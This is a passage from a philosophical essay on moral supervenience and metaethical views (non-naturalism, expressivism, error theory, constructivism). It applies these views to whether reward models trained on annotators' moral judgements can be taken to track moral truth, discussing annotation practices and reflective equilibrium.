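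The view has intuitive appeal. When many lies all turn out to be wrong, this doesn't look like a coincidence. We postulate laws of nature for a similar reason, because it would be odd if massive objects just happened to attract each other every time. Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, add that it would be strange to say that Joyce acted wrongly because she lied but that there is nothing wrong with lying.

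Some philosophers use moral laws to explain supervenience. An act's moral properties depend on its natural properties and on the moral laws. If the laws are necessary, they can't vary, so two acts that differ morally must also differ in their natural properties.

Schroeder illustrates a similar strategy with mathematics. The claim that 2 + 2 = 4 and there are at least five planets could have been false, but only if there had been fewer than five planets, since the arithmetic is fixed. "The nurse did something wrong" might likewise combine a fixed moral truth with a natural one that could have been false. He calls the fixed truths "pure" and the combinations "bastard" truths.

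But the pure truths have to be purely moral, and such truths are hard to find. "Breaking promises is wrong" is about promises as well as wrongness, so if it is necessary, it already connects two distinct things. Schroeder thinks that even if a non-naturalist found purely moral truths, this would at best answer the objection from Hume's principle. We could still ask why those truths are necessary.

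So laws reduce many necessary connections to a few, but leave those few unexplained. Väyrynen presses this point against a related proposal by T. M. Scanlon, which treats truths about which facts are reasons for which actions as basic. Why do these truths hold and not others? If the law is that promise-breaking counts against an act, a non-naturalist may be unable to explain why it doesn't count in favour.

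### Berker's dilemma

Selim Berker doubts that laws help to ground particular moral facts at all. In *An Application in Metaethics* (2021), he argues that there are two ways to state a law and that neither gives it the right role. The law about promises might be either of these:

- Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, *that makes it* wrong in one respect.
- Necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is wrong in one respect.

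If the first is true, the broken promise is enough by itself to make the nurse's act wrong in one respect, so the law is at best a redundant part of the explanation.

The second version doesn't make the law redundant, but it doesn't seem to explain anything either. If it is true, so is the claim that any act that breaks a promise on a Tuesday is wrong in one respect. If the nurse broke her promise on a Tuesday, then by the same reasoning the day of the week would help explain why her act was wrong in that respect. Berker thinks a bare generalisation seems explanatory only when we silently read "because" into it, which takes us back to the first version.

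Enoch answers by distinguishing two kinds of grounding. The broken promise *morally* grounds the wrongness by itself, while the broken promise and the moral law together *metaphysically* ground it. Berker objects that if these are fundamentally different relations, it is a mystery why they always match. Enoch holds that matching is part of the nature of moral grounding. Berker thinks this only restates the mystery, and his objection is a version of McPherson's complaint about bruteness revenge.

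Rosen answers that only some true generalisations are laws. On one of his proposals, the nature of wrongness fixes a list of features that *could* make acts wrong, and happening on a Tuesday isn't on it. Berker replies with a case in which killing is always wrong, even in self-defence. Moral theorists have good reason to take both "killing" and "killing when one's own life is not at stake" seriously, so both are plausibly on the list. In Berker's case, Gertrude kills Hugo when he is no threat to her. Rosen's proposal implies that the absence of a threat helps to make her act wrong, but we have assumed that the absence of a threat makes no difference.

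Berker prefers to treat moral principles as claims about what explains what, which don't themselves explain anything. On this view, the nurse's act is permissible because of its natural features, and the principle states that fact. Fogal and Risberg object that supervenience then becomes puzzling again. If the explanation involves only this nurse and this act, it lacks the generality that laws were supposed to supply, so it doesn't follow that another act with the same features is permissible.

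Both criticisms seem right. If a law explains nothing, the pattern across cases is left unexplained, and it is surprisingly hard to say how a law could explain anything. But even a complete answer to Berker would only show how laws explain particular moral facts, and the laws themselves would still be brute.

### Hybrid properties and the form of moral laws

According to Bhogal's *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, Leary instead postulates properties with "hybrid" essences that connect the natural to the moral. The nurse's act might have such a property, H. It is part of H's essence that any act which relieves someone's pain with his consent has H, and that any act which has H is good in one respect. Relieving the man's pain then guarantees that the act is good in one respect, and we don't need to say that goodness is natural or that its essence involves pain.

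This removes the direct link between pain and goodness, but only by dividing it between the two sides of H. We can ask why there is a property that joins these two sides and not one that joins causing pain to goodness. Leary could reply that it makes no sense to ask why something has the essence it has. Zangwill gives the same reply about moral properties, so Leary's view seems to move the point where explanation stops from moral properties to hybrid ones.

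Bhogal argues against explaining supervenience by moral laws. Suppose that utilitarianism is the true moral law. Bhogal argues that the content of this law doesn't explain why the moral supervenes on the natural, and compares an example from Hilary Putnam. A square peg with sides of one inch won't go through a round hole one inch across. The peg's shape and solidity explain the failure. A description of every particle in the peg and every push doesn't, since the peg would still have stuck if someone had pushed it differently. Similarly, moral facts would still have supervened on natural ones if deontology had been true instead of utilitarianism.

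Two more general features of the laws do seem to make a difference, namely that they are necessary and that together they take natural facts as inputs and return moral facts as outputs. Bhogal grants that these features explain supervenience, but asks why non-naturalists should expect the laws to have this form. The laws about electric charge connect it to other physical properties, and moral laws might similarly have connected moral properties only to each other, as "vicious acts are wrong" does. We should expect laws that run from natural facts to moral facts if moral facts are nothing over and above natural facts, but if the two are wholly distinct, the form of the laws is nearly as surprising as supervenience was.

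Some philosophers would object to the comparison with deontology. If utilitarianism is necessarily true, then "if utilitarianism were false" describes something impossible, and on a standard theory any conditional that begins with an impossibility is trivially true. Bhogal replies that scientists learn from such conditionals. Diamond could not have lacked its covalent bonds, but it is true and informative that without them it would have conducted electricity better.

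That seems a good reply, and it makes Bhogal's argument the clearest case of a brute element being relocated. To explain the form of the laws, a non-naturalist can say that it is in the nature of rightness to be explained by natural facts through general principles. Bhogal finds this promising. But this explanation relies on the nature of moral properties, so it is much the same position as Zangwill's brutalism.

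### Normative necessity and moral luck

Rosen has also suggested that the moral laws are not necessary in the strongest sense. Väyrynen explains Rosen's reasoning. Suppose something is possible as long as it is consistent with the natures of all things. We could know everything about the natures of promises, bandages, refusals and wrongness, and still not know whether it is wrong to bandage a man who refuses. So the natures of these things don't seem to rule out a world that has the same natural facts as ours but in which utilitarianism is true.

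Rosen therefore gives up strong supervenience and relies on normative necessity. A moral law is normatively necessary if it holds and would still have held whatever the natural facts had been. If it is wrong to bandage an unwilling patient, it would still have been wrong if nobody had thought so, if the nurse had trained as a plumber or if gravity had been twice as strong. This captures most of what we want when we say a moral truth couldn't have been otherwise. It also avoids McPherson's argument, because the natural facts no longer necessitate the moral facts in the sense his first premise requires.

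But something is still brute, because nothing could explain why our world has these moral laws and not the laws of some naturally identical world. Bhogal adds that it remains unexplained why the laws lead from natural facts to moral ones.

Väyrynen credits James Dreier with a more troubling objection. If Rosen is right, there is a possible world in which people do everything we do and have the same moral beliefs, but their conduct is monstrous. Parents there love and look after their children as we do, but this is evil, and nobody there could tell. It would then seem to be just our good luck that caring for our children is admirable, which most of us find hard to believe.

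Rosen can say that the luck is less alarming than it sounds, because no change in history, upbringing or physics would have taken us to that world. Our beliefs are therefore not at risk in the way a guess about a coin toss is. This helps with the worry that we could *easily* have been wrong, but not with the worry about evidence, because everything we can observe would be the same in either world.

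Physical laws may be contingent too, but if gravity had been different, dropped objects would have moved differently and we could have noticed. The nurse, by contrast, would have had the same convictions even if the moral laws had been different. Strong supervenience avoids this difficulty by ruling out the second world, but it brings back the necessary connection that non-naturalists found hard to explain.

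### The nurse's law as a target for learning

If there are moral laws, a learned value function is correct when its outputs match theirs. The nurse's case shows what this could involve. Imagine that the laws give a broken promise a weight of −1 and preventing serious harm a weight of +3, and that they subtract 4 when the person helped has not consented. An act is permissible if its total is zero or more. These invented weights produce every verdict in our original table:

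| Case | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She breaks her promise to help a man who accepts | −1 + 3 = 2 | permissible |
| She breaks it to help a man who refuses | −1 + 3 − 4 = −2 | wrong |
| She breaks it by staying at home | −1 | wrong |
| She keeps it and treats nobody | 0 | permissible |

A learner has to discover that lack of consent matters only when she treats someone. A separate fixed weight for "no consent" would count against her in the last row, where there is nobody to ask.

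Many other weights would give the same four verdicts but differ on new cases. If the penalty for ignoring a refusal were 5 instead of 4, the verdicts in all four rows would stay the same. But if a nurse ignored a refusal to prevent a much greater harm, weighted at +5.5, her action would total 0.5 under the original weights and −0.5 under the new ones.

A function could also match the laws in every case by responding to something that always accompanies consent, such as an outstretched arm. Its verdicts would be correct, but anyone who inferred the moral explanation from the features it uses would get that explanation wrong. Berker's example of the Tuesday promise illustrates the same distinction between a true generalisation and a morally relevant feature.

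A reward model has the form that Bhogal finds surprising in moral laws, but only because engineers built it that way, so its form gives us no reason to think that moral laws share it.

### Whether an unexplained law can be known

The fifth premise of the linking argument was that an unexplained principle cannot justify a conclusion. Brutalists deny this, and it does look false as a general claim. An engineer can use the law of gravity to show that a bridge will hold, and her calculation would be no worse if nothing deeper explained that law. She needs good reason to believe the law, which she can have without knowing why it is true.

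McPherson makes the same distinction, although he opposes brutalism. He warns against giving up a general principle we hold confidently just because we can't yet see what explains it, since the order of discovery is not the order of explanation. His argument is about what counts against a metaphysical theory. Someone could accept all of it and become a naturalist without becoming any more or less certain that the nurse acted permissibly.

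A defender of the linking argument could weaken the premise to say that an unexplained principle cannot justify a conclusion unless we have independent reason to believe the principle. Brutalists can accept this, but they must then say what the reason is. The usual answer begins with particular cases. Schroeder, for example, is surer that he has no reason to torture his mother than of any theory of moral properties. We can collect convictions like this, look for principles that fit them, and revise both when they conflict.

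The comparison with gravity is less helpful here. Engineers trust the law of gravity because it predicts what bridges do, and a different law would have led to different observations. Bhogal describes the non-naturalist's moral facts as causally inert, meaning they don't affect anything, including our convictions. If so, it is hard to see why our convictions should match the moral laws.

Brutalists can reply that we know that 2 + 2 = 4 even though numbers don't affect us, so knowledge doesn't always require a causal connection. But mathematicians can usually settle a dispute by checking a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable way to settle whether the nurse may bandage a man who refuses. Nearly everyone still believes after reflection that she may break a trivial promise to help a man who accepts, so brutalists have a stronger claim to know this than to know exactly how much weight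 a refusal has.

A developer could rely on the better-supported principle without explaining it. She would still have to show that the model's scores follow it, and she would need grounds for the principle beyond the annotators' votes, since votes alone would also have supported the Pennsylvania legislators.

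## Anti-realist accounts of the link

Brutalists have trouble explaining how we could know moral laws that don't affect anything. Anti-realists avoid this problem because they think there are no moral facts independent of our attitudes. But they still have to explain why we refuse to judge two cases differently unless we think they differ in some other way. In 1971 the philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that only anti-realists can explain this refusal.

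### Blackburn's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from two claims:

1. It is a conceptual truth that cases with the same natural features have the same moral features.
2. No natural description of a case conceptually entails a moral description of it.

Suppose two nurses each bandage a man who has refused help, and their acts match in every natural respect. The meanings of "wrong" and "permissible" allow both acts to be wrong or both to be permissible, since Kantians and utilitarians can disagree about such acts without misunderstanding each other. But the meanings seem to rule out one act being wrong and the other permissible. Blackburn thinks a realist can't explain why. If wrongness is a further fact about an act, and the natural description leaves open whether the act is wrong, it is strange that one nurse can't act wrongly while the other acts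 permissibly. In 1984 he called this a ban on mixed worlds and compared it to an inexplicable ban on two kinds of people travelling to the same place.

Realists can deny either claim. Roberts doubts that supervenience follows from the meanings of moral words, and Jackson thinks that a correct analysis of "right" would let us infer moral descriptions from natural ones, though the analysis may be far from obvious.

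Sydney Shoemaker and James Dreier object that supervenience is strong, so things with the same natural properties can't differ morally even if they are in different possible worlds. If St Francis was a good man, nobody in any possible world could have matched him in natural respects without being good. Shoemaker therefore says that Blackburn "is trying to explain a non-fact".

Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, thinks this reply defeats only the 1984 version. The 1971 version doesn't mention possible worlds. Its premise is that we can know without investigation that natural twins are moral twins, but not which verdict any natural description deserves. A realist still has to explain why we can know the first without investigation but not the second.

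Noonan's own explanation uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's invented name "Julius", which refers to whoever invented the zip. The inventor was in fact Whitcomb L. Judson. If two women have exactly the same acquaintances, we know without any research that either both of them know Julius or neither does. But if we learn that both know Whitcomb L. Judson, we can't tell whether they know Julius until we look up who invented the zip. This is the pattern that Blackburn found puzzling, but there is nothing mysterious about it.

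Moral words might work in the same way. Following Hume, Noonan suggests that "virtue" names whichever natural property of people's characters gives us a pleasing feeling of approval. Hume thought this property was being useful or agreeable to oneself or others. We would need experience to discover which property it is, but not to know that two characters alike in all their natural properties are equally virtuous.

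In a related reply, Dreier suggested in 1992 that "good" names a natural property as part of its meaning, as "water" names a physical kind. Franzén objects in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience* that this is believable only for morality. R. M. Hare introduced the topic in 1952 with an example about paintings. We can say that two pictures are exactly alike except that one is signed, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. The same goes for funny jokes and nice rooms, but few realists think that "nice room" names a natural kind. Noonan's account seems less exposed to this objection, because "nice" could name whatever features of rooms please us.

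Blackburn's argument therefore doesn't refute naturalism. It is more effective against non-naturalists, who can't say that "good" names a natural property. McPherson rejected their reply that supervenience is part of what moral words mean. Moberger (2019), in *The Mackiean Supervenience Challenge*, adds that even if the reply succeeds, non-naturalists also need the more specific claim that some natural property necessitates some moral property of an entirely different kind. This claim can't be a conceptual truth, since it implies non-naturalism, which nobody thinks is true by definition.

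### A rule about judgements

Anti-realists can treat supervenience as a rule about moral judgment. In James Klagge's version, anyone who believes two cases are alike in every natural respect but still judges them morally different makes a mistake. We can accept this rule without supposing that moral properties exist.

We still need to know what kind of mistake this is. Suppose Ann says that one nurse acted wrongly and the other didn't, but admits she can find no other difference. Her judgement might be false, or she might have no grounds for it. She might be misusing the word "wrong", or she might be morally at fault, perhaps for playing favourites. Hare and Blackburn both thought this kind of mistake was a misuse of the word, and they tried to explain why the word has this rule built into it.

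Hare and Blackburn are both non-cognitivists, who hold that a moral judgement is more like a command or an attitude than a belief about moral facts. Hare thought that we use moral words largely to teach standards, and that a pupil can learn a standard only from a pattern. A tutor who praised one nurse and condemned another who was identical in every natural respect would teach nothing. Blackburn's explanation is that moral attitudes exist to guide decisions, and we have to base decisions on features of the situation we can recognise.

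Allan Gibbard thinks that to judge that someone ought to do something is to plan to do it if one is ever in her situation. A nurse can plan to stop if the patient refuses, but she can't plan to stop in one case and carry on in another if she can't tell them apart. Gibbard concludes that we can't plan to act differently in cases that match in every ordinary factual respect. Our actual plans are incomplete, but he argues that we are committed to whatever would hold however we completed them. Since every complete plan would involve acting the same way in such cases, we are already committed to doing so.

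Critics such as Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon reply that these purposes don't require so much consistency. A nurse will never work in a world where gravity is twice as strong, so a tutor whose standards would change in such a world could still teach her everything she needed. A rule's usefulness also doesn't make it part of a word's meaning. Everyone benefits when drivers keep to one side of the road, but a driver who swerves to the other side hasn't misunderstood the word "road".

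Franzén has a good answer to the worry about distant worlds. Hare remarked that his taste in rooms might have been different, which suggests that other rooms would then have been nice. By the same reasoning, kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it. Blackburn rejects this reasoning because we judge imagined situations by our actual attitudes.

Franzén makes this idea precise by borrowing a theory of the word "tasty". On this theory, a sentence is true or false relative to a pair (w, g), where w is a possible world and g is a complete set of tastes, with a verdict on every flavour. Words like "would have" change w but not g. Someone with a trained palate can therefore deny that cheap wine would have been tasty if she had never trained her palate. To like a wine is to like its flavour, so any wine with the same flavour gets the same verdict, in every possible world, because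 g stays fixed. But it takes experience to find out which flavours count as tasty under g. Replacing g with a broader "sensibility" that includes moral attitudes gives strong supervenience for morality too.

An objection from Atiq (2020), in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, applies to the step from wine to morality. Suppose Fred and Bob are alike in every feature that two people could share. Someone might still want to treat Fred better, just because he is Fred. That may be unfair, but it isn't confused. If moral judgements merely express such desires, "I ought to help Fred but not Bob" makes sense too. Liking a flavour is liking a property, but loving Fred need not be. Franzén would have to show that moral approval is more like liking a flavour than like loving Fred.

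Gibbard could say that plans resemble intentions, and that nobody can intend to treat two people differently if she can't tell them apart. Atiq replies that some sensible moral claims don't correspond to anything a person could intend. Perhaps Joe ought to flick a light switch on and off if doing so would cure cancer, even though nobody could know that it would. But Joe can't intend to cure cancer this way. We might appeal to what someone who knew everything would intend on Joe's behalf, but such a person could also tell the two people apart, and so could intend to treat them differently.

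Atiq is an expressivist, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes, but he concludes that supervenience is not part of the meaning of moral words. He treats it as an ordinary moral claim, which we accept because we think that people matter equally and that we should be impartial between them. Ann's mistake would then be a moral one. This seems to be the most honest option for an expressivist, but it means expressivists can no longer use Blackburn's puzzle against realists, because the first of his two claims fails if supervenience isn't a conceptual truth.

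### Dreier's objection and the attitudes in the data

Blackburn and Gibbard later adopted what Blackburn calls quasi-realism. Quasi-realists start from attitudes and try to justify talking as realists do. On this view, to say "It is true that cruelty is wrong" or "Cruelty has the property of wrongness" is just to say that cruelty is wrong.

Dreier points out in *Explaining the Quasi-Real* (2015) that quasi-realists who speak of moral properties must also say that these properties supervene on natural ones, and must then explain why they do. So far they have explained only why our judgements should be consistent. That doesn't explain why the properties supervene, just as explaining why astronomers shouldn't contradict themselves doesn't explain why the planets keep to their orbits. Quasi-realists then seem no better off than the realists they criticised, though Dreier sees some reasons for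 optimism.

A quasi-realist might answer that planets are independent of astronomers, whereas talk of moral properties only restates our moral commitments, so once we have explained the commitment to judge like cases alike, there is nothing left to explain. This answer is consistent, but the more firmly quasi-realists insist on it, the less they mean when they talk about moral properties. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, argues that realists who reduce moral properties to natural ones can copy the quasi-realists' moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant.

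For an expressivist, a function learned from people's moral choices is a model of their attitudes. Like Franzén's g, it returns a verdict on every case we give it. Suppose it gives a high score to the ending in which the nurse stops, and a developer says, "So she did the right thing." The developer is expressing her own attitude, not just reporting the one the model predicted.

On this view, the annotators can still be wrong. If they came to enjoy stories about people kicking dogs, a retrained model would give those stories higher scores. Judging by our present attitudes, we would say that the model had become worse. We can reject a model of the Pennsylvania legislators for the same reason, however well it predicts their votes.

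According to the second premise of the linking argument, we need a linking principle to get from people's choices to conclusions about what is good. An expressivist can reject this premise if the principle has to connect one kind of fact with another, because the developer in our example isn't inferring a further fact about the nurse. But the developer does need some reason to share the attitudes that the model predicts. She might say that these annotators are usually right about such cases. A quasi-realist would happily call that true, but it is also a linking principle. A quasi-realist should therefore object to the fourth premise instead, that nothing explains the principle, and explain it with moral reasons, such as that the annotators are impartial and have considered how the injured man feels.

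### Error theory

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgements are attempts to describe moral facts, but they think there are no such facts. On their view, no act is right or wrong, and everyone who says otherwise is mistaken.

J. L. Mackie defended this view in 1977. We think that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and he asked what this "because" could refer to and how we could detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that realists have to answer these questions, but that asking them doesn't yet show that realists can't. Moberger thinks the questions point to a deeper problem for non-naturalists than the usual one about supervenience.

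Even if the problem is serious, it might only be a reason to suspend judgement about whether anything is morally wrong. Error theorists need a reason to deny that anything is morally wrong. Moberger illustrates the difference with the number of stars in the Milky Way. We have conclusive reason not to accept that the number is even, and equally good reason not to deny it. Error theorists also have to reject naturalism, since naturalists can explain Mackie's "because" by identity or constitution.

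Supervenience seems easy to explain for error theorists who think nothing *could* be right or wrong, since it is then trivially true. Other error theorists say only that nothing is actually wrong, and may allow that torture would have been wrong if there had been a god to forbid it. They still have to explain why, in that possible world, two things with the same natural properties can't differ morally. If supervenience is a conceptual truth, the trivial explanation requires the even stronger claim that the idea of a wrong act is incoherent. Mackie's followers don't usually want to say that. Jonas Olson suggests instead that we have simply adopted moral concepts that require supervenience, but a realist could say the same.

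Bart Streumer has a different argument for error theory. He accepts something like Jackson's argument that moral properties, if there are any, must be identical to natural ones. But he thinks that no moral property could be identical to a natural one, so he concludes that there are no moral properties. He extends this conclusion to every normative property, including the property of being a reason for a belief, and he admits that we can't really believe the resulting theory.

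On an error theory, a learned value function is a systematic fiction. A program trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories could answer questions about them accurately, even though Holmes never existed. The comparison is inexact because moral fiction has many authors. We can check where Holmes lived in Conan Doyle's text, but we have no such text to consult when annotators disagree about the nurse.

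Error theorists can keep using the function. Olson thinks that we should keep making moral judgements because they are useful, and a developer might use the scores to predict what will make people angry or help them cooperate. But error theorists still accept the linking argument's conclusion that reading a score as a moral value is unjustified, and they add that every such reading is false. Streumer's view makes this conclusion less damaging, because if nothing is ever a reason for a belief, then reading a score as a moral value is no less justified than believing that the nurse has a bandage.

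### Constructivism

Constructivists hold that some moral judgements are true, and that the result of a procedure makes them true. An act might be wrong, for example, if it breaks rules that everyone would accept under suitable conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, philosophers generally credit John Rawls with bringing the approach into modern debates, which now include versions inspired by Kant, Hume, Aristotle and Nietzsche.

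Meyers (2012), in *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties*, argues that constructivism explains supervenience better than its rivals. His objection to expressivists is that disapproving of inconsistency is just an attitude people happen to have. On his view, right and wrong depend on the principles that ideally rational people would freely agree to, and such people would insist on principles that treat like cases alike.

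Rational people could agree to draft soldiers by lottery, so that only one of two similar men has to serve. This is compatible with supervenience because the men drew different numbers, which is a natural difference between them. The harder question for Meyers is why ideally rational people would reject a principle that favoured Fred for being Fred. Bob would certainly refuse it, and nobody but Fred would gain from it, so an agreement that needs everyone's consent explains the rejection better than Gibbard's plans do. But this explanation depends on Bob's veto, and a procedure that ignored him wouldn't rule out the principle.

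Different procedures can also give different results when everybody has a say. The first of the two policies for Ann and Ben gave them scores of 9 and 1, and the second gave them 4 each. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Suppose someone behind the veil has an even chance of being Ann or Ben. The economist John Harsanyi thought she should choose the policy with the higher average, which is the first (5 rather than 4). Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst outcome, which here means choosing the second.

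A learned value function would approximate the result of the procedure, and its accuracy would depend on how closely the annotators' situation resembled the one the procedure describes. The resemblance is usually weak. The well-off customers who preferred not to read about the Pell Grant knew they would never need one. Behind a veil of ignorance they might have chosen differently, and their actual choices don't show what they would have chosen.

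Constructivists reject the premise that the linking principle has no explanation. On their view, what makes an act right is that people would agree to it under certain conditions, so the choices people make under those conditions, or close to them, are evidence of what is right. But this doesn't help a developer interpret choices made under other conditions unless she can say how the difference in conditions affects what people choose.

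### Whose attitudes, and which procedure?

Each of these views leaves a developer with a decision that she can't settle from the data. She has to decide whose attitudes to model if she is an expressivist, or which procedure to approximate if she is a constructivist. We might suspect that this decision reintroduces, in a new form, the bridge principle that expressivists and constructivists hoped to avoid.

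Constructivists hold that whatever the participants in a certain procedure would agree to is right. They can describe the procedure in purely natural terms, by specifying what the participants know, what they want and how they vote. Their claim is then a bridge principle connecting natural facts to moral ones, and we can ask what makes it true. Alternatively, they can require the participants to be reasonable and the conditions fair, but "reasonable" and "fair" are evaluative words, so we would need to make moral judgements before we could run the procedure.

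Some followers of Kant reply that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to the procedure. If that were true, we wouldn't have to choose a procedure on moral grounds. But even philosophers who otherwise largely agree are divided on this. Followers of Hume, such as Sharon Street, think that what a person has reason to do depends on the values she starts with. Street accepts that, on this view, a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have reason to torture people. To justify preventing a machine from learning from him, we would have to appeal to our own values.

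The principle also returns for expressivists, but this needn't embarrass them, since they never claimed that we could reach moral conclusions without moral commitments. If someone asks why we should model nurses' attitudes instead of those of the Pennsylvania legislators, expressivists can answer that the legislators denied people the vote because of their race. This is a moral reason, which on their view is the right kind to give. But the legislators could have defended their own choice of annotators in the same way. An expressivist will sincerely say that they would have been wrong, but in saying so she relies on the attitudes that they rejected.

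An error theorist thinks no choice is morally better than another, so she has to choose which fiction to build based only on what she or other people want. On Streumer's view, even those wants wouldn't give her a reason.

Some of these decisions can look like routine engineering. Suppose a developer replaces every name in the training stories with a description such as "the nurse" or "the stranger", so that the model can't learn to favour anyone by name. Hare thought that a genuine moral judgement can't depend on a proper name, so he would have said that she was only respecting the meanings of moral words. If Atiq is right, she has made a moral decision in favour of impartiality. It is a good decision, and it needn't erase special obligations, because "her mother" describes a relation that many people can stand in. But the annotators didn't make this decision, and another developer could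 train a model on their answers with the names left in.

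## How a learned value function could be tested and justified

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 verdicts from annotators on stories like the nurse's. She trains a reward model on 900 of them, and it correctly predicts 95 of the other 100. A critic says the annotators might be wrong about the nurse, so the developer hires new annotators, and the model predicts their verdicts too. If she concludes that the model's scores are morally correct, and not just good predictions, her reasoning is circular, because she has checked judgements against more judgements of the same kind.

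Developers' usual checks don't remove the circularity. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) discusses two of them. The first compares annotators' answers with "gold-standard" labels that the designers supply. When OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT in 2022, for example, its researchers tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. This was a sensible way to find people who shared their views, and the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model with their own preferences, but such agreement is not evidence that those preferences were good.

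The second check measures how far annotators agree. A theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet makes their agreement strong evidence only if they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose 101 annotators independently judge whether the nurse may bandage a man who refuses. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. We should expect the annotators to split roughly 60 to 40 in both cases, so we can't tell from the amount of agreement which case we are in. Annotators who grew up with the same prejudices also fail the theorem's requirement of independence.

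### Preferences as evidence and preferences as source

There would be no circle if people's choices *made* one ending better than another, because the annotators could not then be wrong about which was better. So we need to know whether a developer is treating preferences as evidence of value or as its source. Coyne draws a similar distinction between evidence and authority. Annotators who provide evidence give the developer a reason to believe something, such as that an answer is harmful, while annotators with authority give her a reason to act whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks a group of annotators could have some authority if they were a representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by their judgments.

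Authority can justify using a function without showing that its verdicts are true. If the residents of a building vote to paint the stairwell green, the painter should paint it green, even though nobody thinks green is the correct colour. The case of the nurse's patient is harder to settle by authority alone. The Pennsylvania legislators had the legal authority to vote on suffrage, but they voted wrongly.

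Coyne also warns developers against claiming one kind of justification while relying on another. A company might remove every annotator who disagreed with its staff and then say that the public chose its model's values. The company would seem to have passed responsibility for the model's mistakes to people who never had any control over the model.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, which gives a reason to doubt that preferences are the source of value. On this model, an annotator evaluates the nurse's two endings in several respects, such as helpfulness and reliability, then weighs these against each other, if she can, and then chooses. A dataset records only the choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related objection that preferences contain no information about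 why anyone holds them.

If people choose this way, it would be odd to say that the annotator's choice makes the ending good, since she was trying to respond to something good about it. But this account of how people choose is a claim about psychology, and her values could be mistaken too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards that everyone affected can agree on for particular social roles, such as an assistant's. This replaces preference with agreement, and we can again ask whether the agreement is evidence that the standards are good or, as a constructivist might say, makes them good.

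### Judgements made under better conditions

If preferences are evidence, some are probably better evidence than others. Rawls recommended starting from considered judgements. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, explains that we should first discard judgements that we hold with little confidence, that change from week to week, or that we made while upset. In the nurse's case, we could tell annotators how deep the cut was, give them a day to decide, and exclude friends of the woman waiting in the café.

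According to *Label from Somewhere* (2026), the platforms that recruit annotators reward speed and consensus over reflection, and annotators often complete dozens of small tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes a small study in which participants wrote their ideal answer to a request that annotators disagree about, then spent about 35 minutes marking different lines of reasoning as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Of the five whose revisions it summarises, two changed their ideal answer, two still refused the request but added a reason or an offer of help, and one kept the same answer but added three considerations.

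So a first answer may not be a settled one, although we can't estimate from five people how often this happens. The study also doesn't show whether the revised answers were better. Thinking for longer sometimes leads people to rationalise what they already wanted to do, and the legislators who denied Black men the vote had plenty of time to deliberate.

The main difficulty with appealing to better conditions is that if we call conditions "better" because they lead to correct moral judgements, we must already know which judgements are correct. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes considered judgements as those that people make "under idealized circumstances and without errors", but a developer cannot directly check whether a judgement is free of errors.

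She can partly avoid the difficulty by using conditions that make people more reliable about other things. Tired people make more mistakes in arithmetic, and people who misread a contract misjudge what it requires. We can discover this without moral assumptions, and it would be surprising if tiredness and misreading improved moral judgement. But these conditions mostly remove mistakes about the facts. Someone who knows how deep the cut is may still think that a stranger's refusal doesn't matter. Requiring annotators to be impartial might help with that, but it would be a moral decision, like removing names from the stories.

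### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's next step was to compare considered judgements with general principles and revise whichever seemed less secure. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which the two fit together. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a broader version that also includes background theories, for example from psychology or medicine. The evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the moral judgements they help us assess.

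Suppose we start with four verdicts. The nurse may break her promise to help a man who accepts. She may not bandage a man who refuses. She may not keep her appointment by stepping past a man who wants help. In the fourth case, the man has hit his head and doesn't know where he is. He pushes her away, and we judge, less confidently, that she may not bandage him either. We can then try some principles:

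| Principle | Verdict it conflicts with | What we revise |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep your promises | She may help the man who accepts | The principle |
| Always prevent the most harm | She may not bandage the man who refuses | The principle |
| Prevent serious harm unless the person refuses; otherwise keep your promises | None | Nothing yet |
| The same, but only count a refusal if the person understands it | She may not bandage the confused man | The verdict |

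The third principle fits all four verdicts, but we can still ask why a refusal matters. Plausibly, it matters because people should decide what happens to their own bodies. Doctors can tell us, without relying on any view about the nurse, that a head injury can leave someone unable to make such a decision. We therefore amend the principle and give up our weakest verdict. The description of a case also needs another column, for whether the person understands what he is refusing.

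This is better than counting votes, because a majority verdict can be wrong. Principles also need not always give way to verdicts about cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that people have considered judgements at every level of generality, and we may be more confident that patients have a right to refuse treatment than we are in our verdict about any one patient.

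However, a consistent set of beliefs can be false. Someone who is very sure that only preventing harm matters could keep the second principle and dismiss our verdict about refusal as squeamishness. Her beliefs would then fit together as well as ours do. We might use background theories to find a factual error in her view, but it may not contain one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) is more optimistic about coherence. It offers a formal account of reflective equilibrium for language models, and claims to link coherence with accuracy in theory and in experiments. But researchers can measure accuracy only where they can find out the right answers. We can use an atlas to check whether a model's consistent beliefs about capital cities are true. We have nothing like an atlas for the case of the unwilling patient, so we would have to assume that the link extends to morality.

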